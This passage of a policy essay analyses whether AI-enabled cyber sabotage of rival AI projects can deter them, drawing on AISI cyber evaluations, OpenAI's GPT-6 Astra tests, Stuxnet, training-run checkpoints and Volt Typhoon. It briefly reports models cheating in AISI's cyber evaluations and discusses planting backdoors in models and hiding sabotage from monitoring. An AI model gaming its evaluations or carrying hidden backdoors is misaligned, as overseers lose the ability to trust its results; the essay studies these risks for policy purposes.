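AISI also tracks progress on shorter tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a single program. It measures each task by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth a year instead of less than threefold. Mythos Preview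 and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

These estimates are least reliable for the best models. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so they can't show its limit. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In July, AISI also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason not to put much weight on exact scores. The overall trend is better supported, because AISI calculates from METR's separate tests that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months.

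### What an attempt costs

A full 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI estimates $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download and run. All four models stopped well short of a full takeover on average. AISI doesn't give a price for Mythos Preview. In other cyber tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60.

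Spending more on an attempt makes it more likely to succeed, but the price climbs steeply on hard tasks. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If each doubling adds five points, going from 20 to 40 percent takes four doublings, which turns a $10 attempt into a $160 one. A government could afford many more doublings, but nobody has shown that the pattern holds against a well-guarded target.

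Tokens may also be a small part of what an intrusion costs. Suppose an attempt costs $200 in tokens and works 30 percent of the time. An attacker who can keep trying spends about $670 per success on average. Now suppose that each failure alerts the defender, and that every attempt needs new access to the network, which costs $100,000. The average cost of a success rises to $334,000, nearly all of it for access. These figures are invented, but they show why a cheap test run doesn't imply a cheap attack on a guarded network.

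People's time costs money too. When AISI used AI to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, one model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data. It used less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. But when AISI had models analyze its source code, its most experienced engineers had to separate the important reports from the noise. AISI had expected this approach to need little human effort, but it needed the most.

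Cheap intrusions matter more as capable models spread. AISI found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautions that downloadable models may not match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, criminals will have abilities that only a few companies and governments have today, and the safeguards on a downloaded model are often easy to remove. That would upset the balance that Barnett and Scher say MAIM needs, in which rival governments can break into labs but criminals can't.

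### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI rates the hacking ability of its models under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards a model needs. It first treated a model as "High" in February 2026 and gave later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the same rating. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, "Critical."

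OpenAI's definition of a Critical model covers two abilities, either of which is enough. The first is finding unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, and developing working attacks on them, without human help. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI itself judged that Astra met the definition.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. In one test, Astra successfully attacked a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack. In another test, Astra took under 12 hours to find a way to turn limited access to a hardened operating system into greater control. It had the source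 code in both tests.

Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Astra had no success against fully hardened targets.

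OpenAI and Irregular may not mean the same thing by "hardened." A browser can be hardened and still be only one of several barriers around a data center. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra broke through in 10 of 22 challenges based on software like that in the company's internal systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke through in one. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on this software, because further layers of isolation surround it. An attacker with a model like Astra could probably still get through some of the first layers at an AI company, at least if the attacker had the source code.

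AI agents have broken into real companies, including Hugging Face in July 2026, so their abilities clearly extend beyond simulations. Skeptics have doubted that results on hacking tests mean much outside the laboratory. According to Epoch AI, some pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and was released without causing a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is a reason to doubt the most alarming predictions.

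### What the simulations leave out

The Last Ones mostly tests what happens between getting into a network and doing damage there.

The model already has access when the test begins, and the designers arranged the network's weaknesses into a chain that leads to the goal, so a route always exists. A guarded, state-backed project may have no such route when an attacker needs one, or the only route may require an employee's help.

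The Last Ones also has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A saboteur waiting for a rival to cross a red line might have to stay hidden for months. If the defender has a 2 percent chance of finding the intruder each day, the intruder has a 16 percent chance of staying undetected for 90 days. Cutting the daily risk to 1 percent raises that chance to 40 percent.

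Irregular's tests of evasion come closest to measuring this skill, though they don't last for months. Astra's average success rate was 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 51 percent, even though Astra did much better at finding flaws and carrying out long attacks. The comparison covers two models and a small set of tasks, but it suggests that AI can get better at breaking in without getting better at hiding, and a deterrent that depends on secret access needs both.

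The Last Ones ends when the model has taken over the network. A saboteur would still have to do the damage, and the victim would then try to repair it.

### Adding AI defenders

AISI said in April that it planned to test models against active defenses, but its blog does not yet list results from such a test. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) compared AI attacks on the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders, which could strengthen the machines and respond to intrusions during the attack.

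On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every target when nobody defended them and none against the most effective defense. In a military intelligence exercise, the number of machines it captured fell from all 16 to zero. Defense was only partly effective on a simulated business network, where the attacker advanced a third as fast and captured 45 percent fewer machines.

The attackers in these experiments were less capable than Astra, and most of the authors work for companies in the field. On the smaller networks, the attacker had only one hour, so a defense that merely slowed it down could look like one that stopped it. Still, the large differences suggest that success against an undefended network poorly predicts success against a defended one.

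AI defenders can also fail badly. On the business network, a smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it did not replace compromised passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as it had with no defender.

Detecting an attack may be harder for AI than preventing one. Security Today (2026) describes a test by Simbian, a security vendor, in which 11 models searched realistic activity records for signs of an attack. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but it found an average of only 46 percent of the evidence for each type of attacker behavior. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had found that the same model was often good at securing machines. An AI company might therefore use AI to close many of the ways into its systems and still fail to notice an intruder already inside.

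### Searching the same pool of flaws

AI can help defenders find flaws before attackers use them. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine simple models of ground invasions and software attacks. In these models, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and suggest that it may apply to AI that scales up existing capabilities.

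A small example shows how this could work with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws. The attacker and the defender search separately, and each has the same chance *p* of finding any given flaw. The defender fixes whatever it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds one that the defender missed, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *p*) for each flaw. The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is

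1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰.

When the attacker and defender are both bad at finding flaws, the attacker rarely finds any. As both improve, the attacker gains at first, because it needs only one flaw that the defender missed. Eventually the defender misses so few flaws that the attacker's chances fall again.

Some defenders find flaws but don't install the fixes in time. The last column below shows what happens if only 70 percent of the fixes are in place when the attack comes.

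| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Attacker's chance if the defender installs every fix | Attacker's chance if the defender installs 70 percent of fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 98% |
| 90% | 61% | 98% |
| 99% | 9% | 97% |

A defender that patches slowly gets almost none of the later benefit. If the defender installs 95 percent of the fixes and both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, the attacker still has about a 46 percent chance of success. Once AI makes flaws easy to find, security depends mostly on how fast the defender installs fixes.

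The example leaves out several things that could help either side. New software brings new flaws, which replenish the pool. If both sides use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps a defender who patches quickly. Layers of protection also help the defender. If the attacker has to get through three separate programs, each with its own ten flaws, a 61 percent chance of breaking one becomes a 23 percent chance of breaking all three.

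Defenders can also search for flaws first. OpenAI limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with plans to give more defenders access later. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. If such a head start let defenders find 90 percent of the flaws while attackers found 50 percent, and defenders installed every fix, the attacker's chance in the example would drop from 94 to 40 percent.

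Evidence for the defender's advantage is still mostly about finding flaws. AISI found and fixed the weakness in its own platform, and OpenAI had Astra write patches for the flaws it discovered and reported those flaws to the software's maintainers. These cases show that AI can help with repairs, but not how soon the software's users will be safe, because each user still has to install the patch.

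### Where offense has the advantage

AISI's prices alone can't establish offense dominance, because they leave out the cost of prevention. A small company might be able to stop an $85 attack with routine updates and better passwords. If so, the attack would have succeeded because the company neglected defenses it could afford.

The case for offense dominance is stronger for old infrastructure such as power and water systems. Operators may have to shut down equipment to update it, and some of their software no longer receives updates. Delays in patching leave known flaws open while AI makes them cheaper to find and exploit. But this case rests mainly on reasoning about patching, since none of these tests attacked a working utility. The closest test, Cooling Tower, had no defenders.

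Offense has not been shown to have the advantage against the networks of leading AI developers. Astra's success against software like OpenAI's own suggests they could be vulnerable, and companies in a race may neglect security or add new software faster than they can check it. But these companies also employ skilled engineers, control much of their own code and can patch it quickly, and Irregular's fully hardened targets withstood attack.

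A developer far enough ahead to provoke sabotage would probably have better AI for defense than its rivals had for attack. If intelligence recursion widened that lead, breaking in could become harder just as the rivals grew most desperate to do it. They could still use spies or insiders, but those are the expensive methods that cheap AI hacking was supposed to replace. They might instead attack the data center's electric utility, which could be easier to break into, but doing so would also cut off power to people unconnected to the project.

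## Stuxnet and the sabotage of a training run

Breaking into a rival's network slows its AI project only if the intruder causes damage that takes time to repair. The best-documented case of one state using a cyberattack to damage another's strategic project is Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covertly sabotaging a training run to Stuxnet. International inspectors counted Iran's centrifuges before and after the attack, so outsiders can estimate how much damage it did and how quickly Iran recovered.

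### How Stuxnet worked

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. The IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz were an old design that broke often. As Langner explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Iran coped by building them faster than they failed and installing a protection system that shut off failing machines while the rest kept running.

Langner, a specialist in the security of industrial equipment, found two separate attacks in the code. The older and more complicated one took over the protection system and trapped gas in the centrifuges, so that rising pressure strained their rotors, while operators in the control room saw a 21-second loop of normal readings. The attackers introduced the simpler attack in 2009. About once a month it changed the speed of the rotors, alternating between speeding them up by a third for fifteen minutes and slowing them almost to a stop before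 bringing them back up. Rotors can break as they pass through certain speeds at which they vibrate.

Langner points out that only the pressure attack played back recorded readings, though popular accounts often say the speed attack did too. During the speed attack, the normal control program stopped running, so any screen that displayed rotor speed would have kept showing the last value.

Both attacks took extensive preparation. The attackers apparently knew which parts controlled the centrifuge motors, though the international inspectors did not. Schneier's *More Stuxnet News* quotes a New York Times report that Stuxnet was a joint American and Israeli project, and that Israel tested it on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, his 2014 exchange with Lucas Kello, the political scientist Jon Lindsay cites a reported $300 million that the Bush administration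 authorized for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear program. That sum covered more than Stuxnet, but it excluded the agencies, expertise and experience that the two governments had already paid for.

The attackers could have destroyed much more than they did. Langner writes that they could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges per infected controller by simply letting the pressure rise, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. The code monitored the machines closely so that it could stop before destroying them, which suggests to Langner that the attackers wanted rotors to wear out and break later, as IR-1 rotors often did anyway. Lindsay argues more generally that the attack needed secrecy to accomplish anything, and that this need limited what it could attempt.

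The 2009 version was easier to discover because it spread by itself between computers. VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, discovered it in 2010. Someone had submitted a sample of the older version to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. After the 2010 discovery, Lindsay notes, Iran received free analysis and software fixes from security researchers around the world.

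### Counting the broken centrifuges

In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis says Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. The figure has a good basis, but it is a percentage of a different total.

The figure fits an estimate by Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* They inferred from the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects the plant, that Iran replaced about 1,000 broken centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That was about 11.5 percent of the 8,692 installed at the plant's peak.

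There is no public information on how many controllers Stuxnet infected, so outsiders don't know how many centrifuges it could have affected. The worst damage was in section A26 of the plant, which held 2,952 centrifuges. If all the broken machines were there, and the code never reached the rest of the plant, it broke about a third of the machines it could reach. *Stuxnet: Digital Industrial Sabotage or Cyber-Weapon of Mass Destruction?* repeats a press estimate that Iran lost roughly a fifth of its centrifuges. That figure may come from counting all 1,804 centrifuges in the groups that Iran disconnected, which made up 21 percent of the total.

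Abecassis asks whether sabotage can stop a project. The share of the whole plant is the right figure for that question, because Iran could keep enriching uranium with everything that still worked. But 11 percent is a poor measure of how destructive such code can be, because the attackers may have reached only part of the plant, and they held back in the part they did reach.

It is also uncertain how much of the breakage Stuxnet caused. Up to 10 percent of IR-1 centrifuges failed in an ordinary year, which would be up to about 870 in a plant of that size, so losing 1,000 in a few months was far above normal. Albright and colleagues considered whether Iran had built the machines in A26 badly, but that would not explain why the machines took so long to fail. But Albright's team could not confirm that the plant used the motor equipment that the code searched for before attacking. *Are Cyber-Weapons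 Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of Stuxnet's impact circumstantial and inconclusive.

### How much time it bought

Iran's production of enriched uranium rose during the three months when the centrifuges broke, and it stayed up. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013.

Output rose, but it might have risen faster without the attack. The plant was producing far less than its designers intended. Six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in A26 were still out of use in August 2010, more than six months after the breakage, and Iran was using more raw material to get the same amount of product. Still, the damage lasted half a year in one section but held back the plant as a whole for much less time.

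Slayton's estimate of less than three months' delay fits this record. Lindsay, whom the Cato Institute quotes, concludes that Stuxnet at best produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate." Barzashka suggests that the 2009 version may even have been a net benefit to Tehran.

Barzashka also criticizes Stuxnet's timing. Iran was not about to build a bomb in 2009 or 2010. In a report that Firstpost quotes, she argues that a cyberattack could have gained valuable time to deal with the threat by other means if Iran had already begun making weapons-grade material. Timing would matter for AI too. A month's delay makes little difference when superintelligence is years away, but it could make a large one if a rival is about to finish and the saboteur can use the month to negotiate or catch up.

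### Whether Stuxnet deterred Iran

For most of the operation, Iran did not know it was under attack. Its engineers saw centrifuges break, as they always had. Nobody told Iran what it had to stop doing, or promised that the breakage would end if it complied. Stuxnet was brute force rather than coercion in Schelling's terms, and it could not have deterred Iran while it stayed secret.

After the discovery, Iran knew that its enemies had reached control systems that weren't connected to the internet, and it could expect them to try again. Its leaders played down the attack. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges, and the head of the atomic agency said that Iran had caught the virus before it did any harm. Iran kept installing centrifuges and stockpiling enriched uranium until November 2013, when it agreed to freeze parts of the program during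 negotiations with the major powers. Fear of more sabotage may have contributed to that decision, but the production record contains no evidence that it did.

Lindsay doubts that weapons of this type can deter at all. A state can't display them as it does missiles, because the target can fix a vulnerability once it knows about it. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013), he concludes that states find cyberattacks most attractive when deterrence is intact. A government that is afraid to start a war may resort to secret sabotage instead. If so, Stuxnet was more a result of its makers being deterred from open war than an example of deterrence by sabotage.

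Stuxnet offers no evidence that a state will give up a project because it expects sabotage, although Hendrycks and Khoja name the American effort against Iran's nuclear program, which included Stuxnet, as their nearest precedent. Defenders of MAIM could fairly reply that Stuxnet's makers probably never meant it to deter anyone, so it can't count as a failure of deterrence. The evidence is also hard to separate from other events. Lindsay now treats Stuxnet as part of two decades of secret campaigns, according to the Hertie School's *Stuxnet revisited*, an announcement of a talk he gave there. He thinks Stuxnet has influenced ideas about cyber warfare more than cyber warfare has affected Iranian enrichment.

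### Checkpoints and rollback

Thousands of chips work together to train a large AI model, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, in a long series of small steps. Some chips will fail even if nobody interferes, so developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and anything else needed to resume from that point. Returning to an earlier checkpoint is called a rollback.

Checkpoints protect a developer much as spare centrifuges protected Iran, but they are easier to replace. Iran had to build a new machine for each one that broke, whereas a developer can copy a checkpoint almost for free and store the copy elsewhere. How much training progress a rollback saves depends on the type of sabotage.

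Visible disruption stops the run or deletes part of it. If the developer saves a checkpoint every six hours, it loses at most six hours of computation. Most of the delay comes afterward, while engineers work out how the attacker got in and make sure the attacker is gone. An attacker who also destroyed every checkpoint could erase the entire run, but a copy on a disconnected system would prevent that.

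With hidden degradation, the run continues but produces a worse model. The developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before the damage began, so the loss grows until someone notices. If engineers discover on day 60 that something has been corrupting the model since day 20, they lose 40 days of work. If they can't tell when the corruption started, they may return to an earlier checkpoint to be safe and lose more.

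Damage to power or cooling leaves the checkpoints intact but may leave the developer without a working data center. Iran blamed sabotage for a blackout at Natanz in April 2021. Albright told The Intercept (2021) that power is easy to restore. But centrifuges have to slow down gradually, and he suspected that the saboteurs had also cut the backup supply so that the sudden stop would wreck some of them. Chips have no moving parts to break this way, so a short blackout would probably cost an AI project little more than the progress since its last checkpoint. If the attack ruined transformers, pumps or chips, the delay would depend on how soon the developer could replace them or move the run to another data center.

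Destroying enough hardware through a computer network would be difficult. Abecassis points out that an AI project's chips may differ in design and belong to several organizations, so one piece of code is unlikely to work on all of them. Once the operators noticed machines failing, they could turn off the power to save the rest. This argument is weaker for a run in a single data center with identical chips, the setup Hendrycks and colleagues expect the most dangerous projects to use.

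### Whether sabotage can hide in a training run

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the unpredictability of training to hide sabotage, since two runs with the same design can turn out differently. Abecassis argues that developers track a model's performance so closely during training that they could plausibly notice interference long before the run ends.

Both can be right, because they concern different amounts of damage. To use invented figures, suppose that a developer's runs normally finish within 3 percent of the performance it forecast. Sabotage that lowers performance by 2 percent will pass for bad luck, but it will hardly make the model less dangerous. A 20 percent loss could make the model meaningfully less dangerous, but the engineers would stop the run to find out what was wrong. Stuxnet's makers faced the same choice, and they kept the damage small for as long as they cared about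 secrecy.

Slowing a run down slightly has the same limitation. If hidden sabotage wasted a tenth of a project's computing time, it would have to continue for about five years to set the project back six months.

Hidden sabotage can do better than this by weakening an ability that developers don't test until the end. Developers who notice a problem may also struggle to find its cause. Langner says that control engineers describe unexplained breakdowns as "chasing a demon in the machine," and he regards them as among the most frustrating problems in the profession. If an AI company rolls back without removing the cause, the model will go wrong again, and the company may spend weeks suspecting its own code. The attack on Natanz went on for months even though the plant's operators could see that machines were breaking.

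But unpredictability also makes it hard for the saboteur to know whether the attack worked. A spy who learns that a rival's new model is disappointing can't easily tell whether sabotage was the cause. The publisher's summary of Lindsay's *Age of Deception* (2025) describes a similar problem in computer networks, where complexity creates opportunities for self-deception as well as deception. A government that wrongly believed it had crippled a rival's project might relax just when the project was about to succeed.

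### A model its owners can't trust

A sabotaged model might also perform well in every test and still contain a backdoor, a hidden behavior that the saboteur can trigger later. Delaney suggests that China could insert backdoors into American models, or just claim to have done so. The United States might then be unable to trust its own AI for sensitive purposes, including the military uses that a decisive advantage would depend on.

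Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint removes a backdoor only if the developer knows that checkpoint is clean, and failing to find a backdoor doesn't prove there isn't one. A developer that wanted to be certain its model was clean might have to start again with new data and freshly checked software. The problem would be worse during an intelligence recursion, because a model with a hidden flaw might pass it on to the successors it helped design.

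Sabotage that makes a government distrust its own model also suits deterrence better than Stuxnet did, because it works only if the victim hears about it. A false claim of sabotage takes almost no effort to make, but the victim can easily dismiss it unless the saboteur proves that it had access. That proof would help the victim find the way in. A government afraid of losing a race might also put a possibly compromised model in charge of important work anyway, which is more dangerous for everyone than a delayed one.

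### Delay or denial

MAIM relies mainly on denial, but most of the damage described above would only delay a project.

Abecassis reports that delay was also the usual result of sabotage in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people act out decisions in an imagined AI race. The players for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides expected sabotage and were slowed by it, but kept racing. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and the results depend partly on what the games' designers assume sabotage can do.

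Sabotage might still work if it delays the rival long enough. Delaney counts it as successful if the delay is at least six months.

If each successful attack destroys 10 days of the developer's work and takes another 10 days to repair, a six-month delay (180 days) requires nine successes. At a 30 percent success rate, the saboteur needs about 30 attempts. AI has made intrusion attempts much cheaper, so 30 may seem affordable.

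But this assumes that the defender learns nothing from being attacked. Suppose instead that each attempt, whether or not it succeeds, teaches the defender enough to cut the next one's chance of success by a fifth. The chances are then 30 percent, 24 percent, 19.2 percent and so on. Even if the attempts never stop, the expected number of successes is only

0.3 + 0.24 + 0.192 + ... = 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5.

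That is a delay of 30 days. There is also about a one in five chance that every attempt fails.

The saboteur could improve on this by making the first attempt more likely to succeed or by letting the defender learn less from each attempt. The attempts in the table continue indefinitely.

| Chance that the first attempt succeeds | Cut in the chance after each attempt | Expected successes | Expected delay |
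|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | one fifth | 1.5 | 30 days |
| 60% | one fifth | 3 | 60 days |
| 100% | one fifth | 5 | 100 days |
| 30% | one tenth | 3 | 60 days |
| 30% | one thirtieth | 9 | 180 days |

Doubling the first attempt's chance of success helps the saboteur exactly as much as halving what the defender learns. But even a saboteur who was certain to succeed the first time would fall well short of six months. With the original 30 percent chance, the saboteur reaches six months if each attempt reduces the next one's chance by only a thirtieth. So access that a saboteur can use repeatedly matters more than an easy first entry.

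The result depends heavily on how much damage each successful attack does. If one hidden attack delayed training by 120 days before anyone found it, 1.5 successes would be enough for a six-month delay. An attack that large is also the most likely to make the developer change its defenses, so the next attack's chance of success might be much less than four-fifths of the previous one's. The saboteur might do better with several unrelated ways in, since discovering one would reveal little about the others. AI could help find them, but a developer that caught one attack would probably search for all of them.

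Time is also limited. At two attempts a month, 30 attempts take 15 months, and the training run may be over by then. Barzashka's argument suggests that a delay is worth most when the rival is close to superintelligence, but a saboteur who waits until then will have time for only a few attempts.

Stuxnet's makers may have faced the problem of repeated access themselves. They had to get the older version onto a computer at the plant by hand, or persuade someone there to open an infected file. Langner suspects that by 2009 they could no longer infect the machines of people who worked on the control systems, although he allows that they may have needed to reach different contractors. He also notes that Iran kept changing how it arranged its centrifuges, which would have made the older attack useless. The attackers responded by making the code spread on its own, which made it much easier to discover.

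## Volt Typhoon and threats that depend on secret access

Stuxnet could not deter Iran while it stayed secret. A state that wants to deter a rival with sabotage has to reveal that it has access to the rival's systems, but it may lose that access by revealing it. China and the United States may already have run into this problem. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies say works for the Chinese state, has spent years inside American infrastructure, apparently to hold access in reserve for a future conflict.

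### What the agencies found

The main official account of Volt Typhoon is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency released with the National Security Agency, the FBI and several allied agencies. The American agencies confirmed that the group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transportation and water organizations on the mainland and in territories such as Guam. In some networks, they found signs that the group had kept its access for at least five years.

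The agencies judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to reach the systems that control physical equipment, so that it could disrupt them. They inferred this because the group, once inside, did little except study the network and keep its stolen logins current. At one organization, it probably took login data from three servers over four years. CISA reports one confirmed case in which the intruders had reached one control system and could have reached another.

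Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, came to a similar conclusion about the group's activity in 2025. In a press report reposted by SoylentNews (2026), he said that hackers closely linked to Volt Typhoon were still getting into American utilities, and that what they took was useful only for disruption or destruction. The evidence of preparation is strong, but none of these accounts describes an attack on the equipment. The access may also serve ordinary spying. *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that US officials consider the same targets valuable for intelligence.

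An intruder has an even chance of staying hidden for five years only if the daily risk of discovery is about 0.04 percent, far below the 1 or 2 percent in the earlier example. But only the longest intrusions lasted five years, and some of the victims were small organizations with little security. Intruders would probably find it harder to hide for years inside a leading AI company.

### What Chinese officials have said

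Chinese officials have publicly denied responsibility. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* reports that they have blamed the campaign on a criminal outfit, and The Tribune's *China privately admitted to US infrastructure cyberattacks* reports that they have dismissed such accusations as exaggerated.

Chinese officials reportedly took a different position at a closed meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the meeting, reported that the Chinese delegation had linked the intrusions to growing American support for Taiwan. Schneier, in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, quotes the Journal's description of the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous," but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. SecurityWeek adds that US officials concluded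 that China wanted to scare the United States out of getting involved over Taiwan. These accounts all repeat the Journal's story, so the only evidence of the admission comes from one newspaper's anonymous sources.

If the Americans understood the remarks correctly, China was using its access as a threat. This revealed very little, because the US government had published its findings ten months earlier. In the remarks as reported, China also left out much of what Schelling thought a threat needs. It did not say how much support for Taiwan would bring an attack, or promise that the hackers would leave if the United States held back.

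### The cyber commitment problem

A state can use military force to win a fight, or display it to warn an opponent not to start one. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016), the political scientists Gartzke and Lindsay argue that these uses conflict when the force depends on secrecy. Japan could not have threatened the United States with its planned attack on Pearl Harbor, because the Americans would have dispersed their fleet. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the commitment problem and think cyber operations suffer from an extreme version of it.

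If a government warns a rival AI company that it can wreck the company's training runs, the company has no reason to believe this without proof, since anyone could make the same claim. But if the government proves it by describing the weakness it would use, or by showing a file it could have copied only from a certain machine, the company's engineers learn where to look and what to repair. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that within weeks of Stuxnet's discovery, defenders had patched the flaws it used.

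A cyberattack that depends on one flaw fails once the target fixes it, but a missile threat still works after disclosure because the target can't do much with the information. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases. If a hypothetical country has 100 missiles and its enemy learns enough about them to shoot down 90, the other ten still arrive, and a single missile can destroy a capital city.

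Keeping the access secret avoids this but creates another danger. Gartzke and Lindsay imagine a state that has secretly disabled part of a rival's nuclear forces. The attacker knows it would win, but the rival still trusts its weapons, so neither side backs down. In an AI race, a company that believes its network is secure will carry on with a forbidden project. A government with hidden access to that network may expect to stop it easily and see little need to bargain.

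Gartzke and Lindsay allow an exception for attacks that the target can't repair in time, such as tampering with hard-to-reach hardware. A saboteur who had tampered with a data center's chips before delivery could reveal this and still have a threat, because replacing thousands of chips takes longer than installing a patch. But such access is difficult to get, and cheap network intrusion does not provide it.

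### When states reveal secret weapons

Governments sometimes reveal capabilities that depend on secrecy. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, advise them to consider how unique the capability is and how easily the adversary could counter it. Green and Long recommend hiding a capability that is irreplaceable and easy to counter. Revealing a capability is safer when the state has others like it, especially if the adversary will be slow to respond.

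In their Cold War examples, the United States kept one capability secret and revealed another. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States developed ways to interfere with Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. It kept the program secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. Lindsay (2020) writes in *Digital Strangelove* that the Soviets did change their procedures after a spy in NATO told them about the program. In 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defense communications to prove that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

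In *Conceal or Reveal?*, a later article, Green and Long (2020) apply this reasoning to long peacetime competitions. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they can potentially duplicate it and when the adversary may not be able to counter it. MAIM describes such a competition, so this finding is more favorable to it than Gartzke and Lindsay's argument. But if a state revealed its access to an AI developer that patches quickly, the developer could soon close off that access. A state could more safely advertise a threat to the electric utility that supplies the developer's data center, because the utility would take longer to fix its systems.

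### Whether cheap access solves the problem

If AI makes it easy to find new ways into a rival's systems, a government could reveal or use one and still threaten the rival with the others.

The table below uses invented figures and assumes that each way into the defender's network has a 50 percent chance of working when the government needs it. The last column also assumes that disclosing one way in makes the defender search its whole network, with a 50 percent chance of finding and closing each of the others.

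| Separate ways in at the start | Chance that at least one works, with no disclosure | After disclosing one | After disclosing one and prompting a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 97% | 94% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 92% |

Disclosure destroys the threat if the attacker has only one way in, but hardly matters if it has ten. In the middle rows, the effect depends on how the defender reacts, and a company that learns of a foreign intruder will surely search. With five ways in, the attacker would reach the 86 percent success rate that deterrence required in the earlier example only if the defender did not search and every successful entry ruined the project.

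The rival also can't tell how many other ways into its systems the government still has. A government that expects to lose its last one has nothing to gain by keeping it secret. It might reveal that access as a bluff, hoping the rival will assume that no government would give up its only access and that it must therefore have more.

Offense dominance, as defined here, does not guarantee that a threat of sabotage will last. Preventing every intrusion can take far more resources than carrying one out, but a defender can close a particular hole with almost no effort once someone has pointed it out. The threat survives only if the attacker finds new ways in at least as fast as the defender closes the old ones.

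### What Volt Typhoon can replace

Volt Typhoon hides its location by routing its traffic through other people's hacked devices, such as home routers. US authorities disrupted one of these relay networks in December 2023, but the group quickly started rebuilding it. Computer Weekly's *China's Volt Typhoon rebuilds botnet in wake of takedown* (2024) reports that researchers found this rebuilding under way nine months after the takedown became public.

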